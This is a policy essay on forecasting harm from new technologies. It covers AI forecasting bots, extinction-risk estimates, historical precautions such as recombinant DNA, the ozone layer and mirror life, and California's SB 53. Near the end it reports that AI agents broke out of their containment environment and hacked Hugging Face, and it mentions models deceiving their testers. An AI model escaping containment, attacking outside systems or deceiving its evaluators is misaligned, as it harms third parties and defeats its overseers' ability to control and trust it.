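In 2026, AI systems caught up with very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

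The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in human forecasting, replied that the institute had last surveyed the superforecasters in 2024, and had surveyed them individually even though they forecast best in teams. This is a fair criticism of that test, but it doesn't explain the Metaculus tie, in which a current human team answered the same questions as the bots. A more worrying objection is that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the prediction-market prices it was shown. If the newer systems also rely on market prices, they may do worse on questions that have no betting market, including most questions about the harms of a new technology.

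The low price of AI forecasts could matter to governments. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, found that the most successful bot makers spent about $1.40 a question. At that price, a ministry could watch more possible dangers at once than governments have ever been able to. It could put a thousand questions to such a bot every week for less than $1,500, and look into the ones where the answer had changed.

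Officials would like even more to ask what each of their options would lead to, but the bots are less proven at this. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Even a good answer to a conditional question can mislead. If a bot predicts that a serious AI accident is more likely in countries that restrict AI, that might be because restrictions cause accidents, or because governments impose restrictions when they already see trouble coming. To separate the two, a forecaster has to hold other circumstances fixed, which takes a very large number of forecasts. AI can produce them cheaply, but nobody has shown that the results are right. The institute is testing this on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one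 decision and see what difference it makes.

AI is also unusually hard to forecast. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. A government that wants to regulate AI would therefore be relying on AI forecasters in the area where they have done worst, and in many cases would be using a company's product to forecast the company's own industry.

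Making forecasts easier to produce also does not make officials act, and they could ignore a bot's forecasts as easily as the long-range intelligence forecasts that Fuerth described. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that forecasts will change minds only if people can see how good they are and the reasoning persuades those with a lot staked on the opposite view.

### Forecasts of harm

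Nearly all scored AI forecasts are about capability, such as test results, or about money. Forecasts of harm are much harder to score, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants were paid to argue over their forecasts for months, but few changed their minds.

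The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many other drivers, but no set of past cases resembles extinction by AI. Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, although this has never happened, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory exists for how AI might escape control. Forecasts of extinction by AI therefore depend on the forecaster's own judgement, which a doubter might accept if the forecaster's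 past predictions were accurate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most original point is that a good track record wouldn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare dangers are reliable. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1% would call a one-in-a-million danger 1%, overstating it by a factor of 10,000. Yet on a broad mix of questions, this forecaster would score almost the same as one who always reports the true probability. By their calculation, it would take something like a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart by Brier score. They add that a government which limits people's freedom owes them a reason, and that a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 3% is a weak one.

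The best reply is that nobody can avoid making such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented catastrophe, and it is based on no more past cases than the 3% estimate. A government that does nothing is acting as if the probability were low. If it states a number, others can at least see its assumption and ask for its reasons.

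Changes in a forecast can also be useful, even when the event is unusual. In mid-December 2021, when respectable commentators were still arguing that Russia wouldn't invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34%. By 11 February it was 70%, and Russia invaded on the 24th. Those forecasters had more evidence than forecasters have with AI, since countries have invaded one another before and satellites could photograph the troops. But tracking forecasts can also work for the steps towards an AI disaster, such as models deceiving their testers in real use. People who disagree widely about the risk of extinction can still say which of these steps would change their minds.

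Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should put 3% or 0.38% into a cost-benefit formula as if it were a measurement, but they don't show that officials can do without any estimate. The gap between the two figures matters only if the probability at which a policy breaks even falls between them, and in that case neither group's figure should settle the question.

### From capability to harm

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions with their views on long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero. The accurate forecasters weren't noticeably more or less worried than the others. The tournament therefore gives little support to the idea that whoever was right about AI's abilities will also be right about its dangers.

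Forecasting harm takes more than forecasting capability, because somebody also has to misuse the ability or lose control of it, and the defences have to fail. For example, a forecaster could be certain that AI will be able to design a dangerous virus and still know only that the chance of this leading to an outbreak is between 1% and 50%. According to Todd's review, he and most other forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they were right that it wouldn't have large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

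A forecaster's record on AI capabilities is some evidence about their forecasts of harm when those forecasts depend on how soon AI becomes powerful. In 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, existed. Any who thought extinction unlikely because they thought powerful AI was far away now have good reason to raise their estimates of the risk. Those who thought it unlikely because people would keep powerful AI under control have much less reason to do so.

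### What officials can ask for

An official may want to know whether AI will soon help amateurs make biological weapons. Nobody can score a forecast about that, because people will disagree about what counts as "soon" and "help". A better question is whether, by the end of 2027, a controlled trial will find that novices with an AI model complete a particular laboratory task at least twice as often as novices with only a search engine. That question will have a yes-or-no answer, which is relevant to how much risk AI adds beyond existing tools.

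A question can also become too narrow. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. The official should therefore ask several questions about the underlying concern, including whether anyone is trying to misuse the model and whether its safeguards are working.

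Next, the official should run a small Delphi survey of both specialists and good general forecasters, and perhaps include one or two bots, since they now cost so little. The median is usually the best single figure, but the official should keep the outlying answers, because the people who gave them may know something the others don't. The official should also add a forecast that simply extends the current trend, since participants in the 2022 tournament struggled to beat that kind of forecast.

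Each forecaster should give a range and explain what it rests on. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates why with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Those sides suggest a one-in-three chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six, depending on the sides you haven't seen. Similarly, an expert who says "25%" may have strong evidence that a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, or almost no evidence at all. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

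Finally, someone other than the forecasters should record every answer with its date and reasons, and score it once the outcome is known. The record has to be complete because people remember their successes better than their failures. Some of the questions should close within months, so that the official can look at the scores before deciding.

A forecast deserves little weight, whatever its conclusion, if any of these is true:

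- It has no date, or it says only that something "could" happen, so nothing would ever prove it wrong.
- The forecaster's good record is on another kind of question. Someone who calls elections well hasn't shown any skill at predicting epidemics.
- The record comes from questions whose answers were already known. Bots often do well at "predicting" the past because the outcome has leaked into their training or their search results.
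- It gives a precise figure without any explanation of where the figure came from. Nobody knows enough about extinction to tell 3% from 3.4%.
- The many forecasters who agree have all read the same source, or the many bots all run on the same model. Ten copies of one guess are still one guess.
- It has stayed the same while the facts changed, and the forecaster can't name anything that would move it.

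## Learning from earlier warnings: recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and mirror life

Few forecasts of harm from new technologies have been settled, but enough time has passed to judge two warnings that led people to act before anyone had observed the harm. In the summer of 1974, biologists halted some of their own experiments for fear of creating new diseases, and chemists warned that the gas in spray cans would thin the ozone layer. The biologists were probably wrong about the danger, but the chemists were right. A third warning, from December 2024, concerns mirror organisms, which nobody has made yet.

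### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and get bacteria to copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out of the laboratory and into people, and Berg put the experiment off.

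In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of scientists at MIT, and in July they published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The signatories conceded that they were judging a potential risk with hardly any experimental data. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science.

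About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Twenty-five years later, The Scientist described the meeting as contentious and gruelling. The participants agreed that most of the work could start again if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) made these conclusions official in May. The precautions included physical barriers, such as filtered air and sealed cabinets, and biological ones. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which gave some protection even if a technician made a mistake.

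In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued guidelines on the same plan. They set four levels of physical containment and prohibited a few experiments. To test whether the fear was justified, a group at the NIH put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The group reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus alone. The NIH relaxed its guidelines that year and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s most experiments required only good laboratory practice.

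The relaxation of the guidelines helps show whether the precautions prevented harm or the danger was never there. Scientists have done most recombinant DNA work under the much lighter rules that followed, and no known epidemic has come from it. So the alarm was probably false for ordinary experiments, and waiting for evidence of harm before adopting precautions would probably not have hurt anyone's health, though it might have done political harm. Even with the guidelines in place, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress considered laws that scientists feared much more than their own rules.

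The moratorium lasted only seven months, but the guidelines held back research on tumour viruses for years. James Watson, who had signed the letter, became one of the harshest critics of the whole episode and thought the danger imaginary. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, Berg said that calling the halt had been right "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it again.

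Other critics thought the scientists had considered too few risks. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists had been making public policy in private. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to agree in four days. But at about that time the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret biological weapons programme, which went on to use genetic engineering. Deliberate misuse turned out to be a more realistic danger than laboratory accidents.

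### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because these gases don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. The scientist James Lovelock, who had found them in the air over the Atlantic, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that the stability of CFCs made them a threat to the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and crop damage.

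The two chemists had measurements of CFCs in the air, laboratory data on how chlorine reacts, and an argument connecting the two, but nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

| Date | Step | What people had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland's warning | Theory, based on laboratory chemistry and measured CFCs |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | The same theory, plus chlorine compounds measured in the stratosphere |
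| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, an agreement to cooperate, mostly on research | Still theory |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole over Antarctica | Observed loss, cause unknown |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol, an agreement to halve CFC use by the end of the century | Observed loss, cause disputed, plus the theory |
| 1990 | Governments agree in London to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 | Observed loss and a measured cause |

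The spray-can bans are the clear case of governments acting on foresight. Oregon passed the first one in 1975, and Sweden, Norway and Canada restricted spray cans at about the same time as the American government. These bans were also the easiest step, because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pump sprays, and many American shoppers had stopped buying the cans before the law changed. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, and for years no government required it.

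The Montreal Protocol was partly a precaution and partly a response to evidence, though it is often cited as a pure example of one or the other. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had found that the ozone over their station each October had fallen by about 40% since the early 1970s. The finding caused widespread alarm, but some scientists blamed air currents or the solar cycle, and the negotiators tried to base the treaty on the older theory of gradual worldwide loss. The aircraft measurements that tied the Antarctic loss to chlorine became public two weeks after the signing.

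The theory correctly identified CFCs as a cause of ozone loss, but estimates of the size of the loss were badly wrong. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the world's ozone. It raised this to about 16% in 1979 and cut it to between 2% and 4% in 1984. An official who read the 1984 figure would have thought the problem was shrinking, a year before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. No model had predicted a hole, because none included the reactions that occur on ice clouds in the Antarctic stratosphere.

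Waiting until ozone loss was observed would have meant doing nothing until 1985. CFC production had been growing by more than 10% a year before the warning. At 10% a year, it would have nearly tripled between 1974 and 1985, but it ended roughly where it started. Some of that growth would probably have stopped anyway, but CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years, so whatever industry emitted in the meantime would still be destroying ozone today. NASA scientists later simulated a world that never restricted CFCs, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. A UN scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the real ozone layer over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066.

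### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would be built from reversed molecules throughout. None exists, and evolution can't produce one from existing life. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the ability to make one is at least a decade away, while Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate ten to thirty years.

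On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make mirror life. They included two Nobel laureates and published a 299-page technical report alongside the article, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that limit bacterial populations. Mirror bacteria might escape all of them, spread like an invasive species, and infect people, animals and plants. Most antibiotics wouldn't work against them. The WHO thinks that scientists could perhaps, with great difficulty, develop treatments for people, but that protecting every other affected species would probably be impossible. It also sees few benefits in making mirror life,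 because chemists could produce useful mirror molecules without it.

The 38 scientists therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror organisms, which they oppose "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This strong form of the precautionary principle is easier to defend here than for drugs or nuclear power because so little would be lost by not creating them. In the earlier example with invented numbers, reducing the loss from a measure from 4 to 0.4 would lower the threshold for acting from 5% to 0.5%, assuming no chance of a timely response.

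The main objection is that the danger is untested. In September 2025 scientists discussed it at a workshop requested by a nonprofit that eleven of the *Science* authors advise. In the proceedings, the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), individual speakers say that significant evidence needed to assess the threat is missing and that natural barriers may prevent anyone from creating a living mirror organism. Nobody knows how well mirror bacteria would feed themselves in a world full of nutrients of the wrong handedness, or how quickly an immune system might come to recognise them. One speaker thought it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* quotes Jonathan Jones, who helped write the technical report, as saying that the risks "are not imminent".

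This uncertainty does little to weaken the case against making a mirror organism, since the obvious way to resolve it would be to make one. It matters more for the research that leads there. Some scientists would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Others think large obstacles would remain even after someone built one. A ban that started so early might also deprive patients of some useful drugs, so it ought to require a stronger justification.

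The first international conference on mirror life was held at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on making mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't pay for such work, according to ECOticias. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* reports that an expert roundtable held by the UK Government Office for Science recommended preventing mirror organisms, and that Germany's biosafety commission called for a broad debate but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, and leaving regulation of the underlying technologies until after more discussion. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for agreed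 red lines and a dedicated global forum.

All of this is advice, apart from the funders' refusals, and in November 2026 Glickstein and colleagues still described the policy discussions as emerging. Voluntary restraint may be enough while the work is so difficult that only a few well-funded laboratories could attempt it. But the UN board expects progress with mirror molecules to make the organism cheaper to create and allow a wider range of people to try. BBC Science Focus mentions bioterrorists and rogue states, and neither is likely to follow a code of conduct. Governments can probably wait a few years before restricting the tools, but if the warning is right, they would need to act before anybody makes the organism, because nobody could reliably recover it after a leak.

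### How often early warnings are wrong

The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first volume covered hazards such as asbestos and mad cow disease, and every case was a missed warning. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. The book also includes a chapter by Farman on the ozone layer, a case that can be read as early action because of the spray-can bans, or as a long delay because thirteen years passed between the warning and the Montreal Protocol.

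A collection of disasters can't show how often warnings are wrong, because the editors knew how each case ended. To fill this gap, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction and checked each against scientific reviews. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk didn't exist. Hansen and Tickner described the study again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, and listed all the verdicts.

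| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a disease of American maize called southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu. Swine flu was the worst of them. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 influenza, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme. They stopped it because the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease. By mid-December,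 107 cases had been reported, six of them fatal.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions. Their result does count against the writers who compiled the lists of overreactions, since those writers were looking for false alarms and most of their examples did not qualify.

But the test made it much easier for a risk to count as real than as false. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Some verdicts do look odd, such as counting the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though most reviews have found little evidence that ordinary amounts hurt people.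 Showing that something is harmless is also very hard. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic".

The share of false alarms depends heavily on the undecided cases. Excluding the three middle categories after "still undecided" in the table leaves 64 cases, of which four, or 6%, were false alarms. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56%, even if every risk labelled real was real. So we can't tell from the study whether false alarms are rare.

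Hansen and colleagues' sample is also poorly suited to this purpose, because it consists of accusations of overreaction, most of them from a handful of books. It omits recombinant DNA, although the NIH restricted experiments because of a danger that scientists later judged mostly unreal. It also omits the scare over the MMR vaccine, which led British parents to refuse vaccinations, because it includes only cases in which a regulator acted. A better study would list every serious warning made in some past year, whatever happened next, and follow them all up. Neither the agency nor Hansen and colleagues did that.

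### What the successes had in common

The responses to recombinant DNA and to damage to the ozone layer were both successes. Recombinant DNA was probably a false alarm, which people handled with fairly little disruption, while ozone damage was a real danger that they caught in time to limit. Mirror life can't be counted as either kind of success yet.

In the recombinant DNA and ozone cases, specialists described a mechanism that other specialists could start testing at once. Few people had to cooperate, because most of the biologists depended on a few public funders and a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. The first measures were limited to a seven-month pause for recombinant DNA and a switch to spray cans without CFCs. As further measurements came in, the NIH loosened its guidelines and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol. The mirror life warning also describes a mechanism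 that specialists can start testing now, few people would have to cooperate, and the request is limited to not making the organism. Another advantage is that no company sells mirror bacteria, so customers would not lose a product, as they did when CFCs were restricted.

Three cases chosen because people acted early can show that early action is possible and needn't be ruinous. They can't show how often it is right, or that these features made the difference. Answering those questions requires looking at cases that went badly. Leaded petrol is an awkward one, because the warning failed even though the mechanism was known, few companies were involved and critics asked only for safer alternatives. It lacked good follow-up, partly because a single expert came to dominate the field. This suggests that independent measurement after the first decision matters more than the other features, but one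 comparison is weak evidence.

Swine flu is a useful test of the idea of starting small. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have avoided nearly all the harm. The advisory committee never properly discussed this. A few members, including the head of the agency in charge, apparently considered it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long if the epidemic came. They had some reason to think so, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the big outbreaks began.

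## Choosing measures that hold up if the forecast is wrong

A government that can't decide how much to trust a forecast can sometimes choose a measure that would be tolerable whether the forecast is right or wrong. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976, in case the epidemic came, would have been such a measure.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience is the capacity to absorb, correct and learn from dangers after they occur. He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually better.

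Wildavsky had made much the same argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. People normally learn by trial and error. They try something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wildavsky thought critics of nuclear power wanted trial without error, in which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed that test. The test is also extremely expensive, because proving that something will do no harm means ruling out one imagined harm after another.

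He also argued that preventing one danger can create another. In its account of his work, the website Contemporary Thinkers gives the example of a government banning a slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades. Manufacturers may then replace it with one that nobody knows much about. Often the same activity is both dangerous and protective. Jogging, for example, raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it the rest of the time. A country that spends heavily on guarding against every danger it can foresee also has less left to deal with unexpected ones.

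Much of this case depends on wealth, since rich societies can afford hospitals, sturdy buildings and research. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, quote an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. The link between wealth and health is clear across rich and poor countries but less reliable among places that are already rich. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, pointed out that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. So a rule that makes a rich country slightly poorer may not cause any deaths.

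Wildavsky accepted anticipation only when officials knew what the harm would be, how likely it was, and how to prevent it without making things worse. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky wanted mostly resilience where people could predict what was coming or knew what to do about it, but not both. In 1976 American officials knew how to make a flu vaccine but couldn't predict the epidemic, so his rule would have favoured storing the vaccine.

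His 1979 letter sets a looser condition, that society should guard against only the "most likely or most dangerous" evils. The letter and the book conflict when the danger is a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate. A government following the letter could guard against it, but one following the book would mostly not try.

Short thought Wildavsky went too far in inferring from increased safety that new technologies must do more good than harm. Some of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health and acting early, which is anticipation. Short added that the people harmed by an error are often not those who benefit from the trial, and doubted that companies would learn from their errors when ignoring them was profitable in the short term.

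### Harms that leave no second trial

Trial and error worked well after American farmers began spraying inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Beekeepers soon noticed damage to their bees. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) reports that orchard owners were sceptical but paid attention, because they needed bees to pollinate their trees. Entomologists put a net around a tree and its bees, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and growers quickly followed the advice.

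It worked much less well for the arsenic that the sprays left in the soil. Farmers saw bigger harvests straight away, while the arsenic took decades to build up. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained up to 600 parts per million, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. In parts of the Mississippi Valley, the arsenic was still damaging rice crops when Morone and Woodhouse wrote.

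The bees died quickly and growers could easily change when they sprayed, but the arsenic did its damage slowly and nobody could remove it. Trial and error also fails, according to Morone and Woodhouse, when a trial exposes the whole planet at once, as CFCs did, or when there are too many trials to monitor, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals that industry was using. They found that American regulators supplemented trial and error with other strategies, including limiting the damage from a possible catastrophe, leaning towards caution, testing in advance, and deciding which risks to study first. None of the five risks they examined had yet led to a catastrophe in the United States, though they acknowledged that the country might have been lucky.

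Wildavsky's argument fails for a harm that could destroy a whole society. He held that a system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. When a firm goes bankrupt, its rivals can learn from the mistake. But this works only if the failure stays in one part, and an engineered pandemic wouldn't stay in the city where it started. Wildavsky acknowledged a similar limit for backup systems, which help only if they don't fail along with what they back up.

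People can still learn about such dangers by trial and error if they can keep the trials small and contained. The NIH's test of altered bacteria on mice was one such trial. But someone has to run these trials and report the results, and a developer that expects bad news may prefer not to.

### Rules that produce evidence

A government can require developers to run such trials without first predicting the results. Casper and colleagues contrast the process regulation they favour with substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that packets must list nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing only substantive regulation, though not always.

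They propose 15 objectives, none of which depends on which danger turns out to be real.

| Function | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Expertise in government | An institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Documents from developers | Registration of models; intended uses and basic facts; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans for reducing risks; monitoring after release; security measures; computing power; shutdown procedures |
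| Scrutiny of the documents | Access for the public (with redactions) and for the authorities (in full); power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Early notice of problems | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one.

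The case for process rules fits with the economics of option value, since they let a government learn fairly cheaply while it waits. But process rules can also act as substantive ones. If a developer needs an independent assessment before releasing a model, and only a few qualified assessors exist, the requirement also limits what the developer can release and when.

Some people object that 15 sets of requirements would be too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is much less burdensome than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most demanding requirements, such as assessing risks. That is a good answer for large companies, but small developers have made no such promise and have fewer people to do the paperwork. It probably makes sense to exempt them from most of it, at the risk of missing a dangerous model from one of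 them.

Companies also worry about creep, where the information they hand over leads to heavier rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that heavier rules were needed, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This seems right in principle, but in practice an alarming incident report can lead to a hasty law. That is a reason to publish enough detail for people to judge how serious the incident was.

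Perhaps the most serious objection to documentation requirements is that companies will comply without anyone learning anything. Casper and colleagues accept that documents change behaviour only when outsiders scrutinise them. They hope that a developer will take more care if a court might later compare its safety practices with its competitors'. But none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed gave courts that power, and lawyers already advise companies to be careful about what they write down. A regulator may end up with many uninformative documents unless someone can test models independently.

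### California's SB 53

California has tried to write such a law. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed a year earlier. It draws on the California report's advice to "trust, but verify", according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from Scott Wiener's office. Developers design their own safety practices but must disclose them, and public bodies get some power to check them.

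McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains who the law covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. The main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) describe these duties.

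- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, or earlier.
- Large developers must also publish a framework each year that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The statute defines these, roughly, as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
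- Developers must share their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Companies may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, so the fines alone are unlikely to deter anybody. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that the law omits two controversial ideas from 2024, compulsory outside audits and a "kill switch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the bill. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that late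 amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify for whistleblower protection.

In the most revealing incident of the first year, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of their containment environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said this didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, although they must also report some cases in which a model deceives them. This threshold excludes many near misses, which are some of the most useful evidence a government can get. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill. A smaller change would be to make developers report any serious escape, whether or not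 it hurts anyone.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California is seeking the information by subpoena because its new reporting system didn't apply to the incident. It is too early to judge how well that system works for the incidents it does cover, because the statute doesn't require a public summary of them until 2027.

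*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still needs better independent evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the California report that proposed this approach, so even supporters of the law see these gaps.

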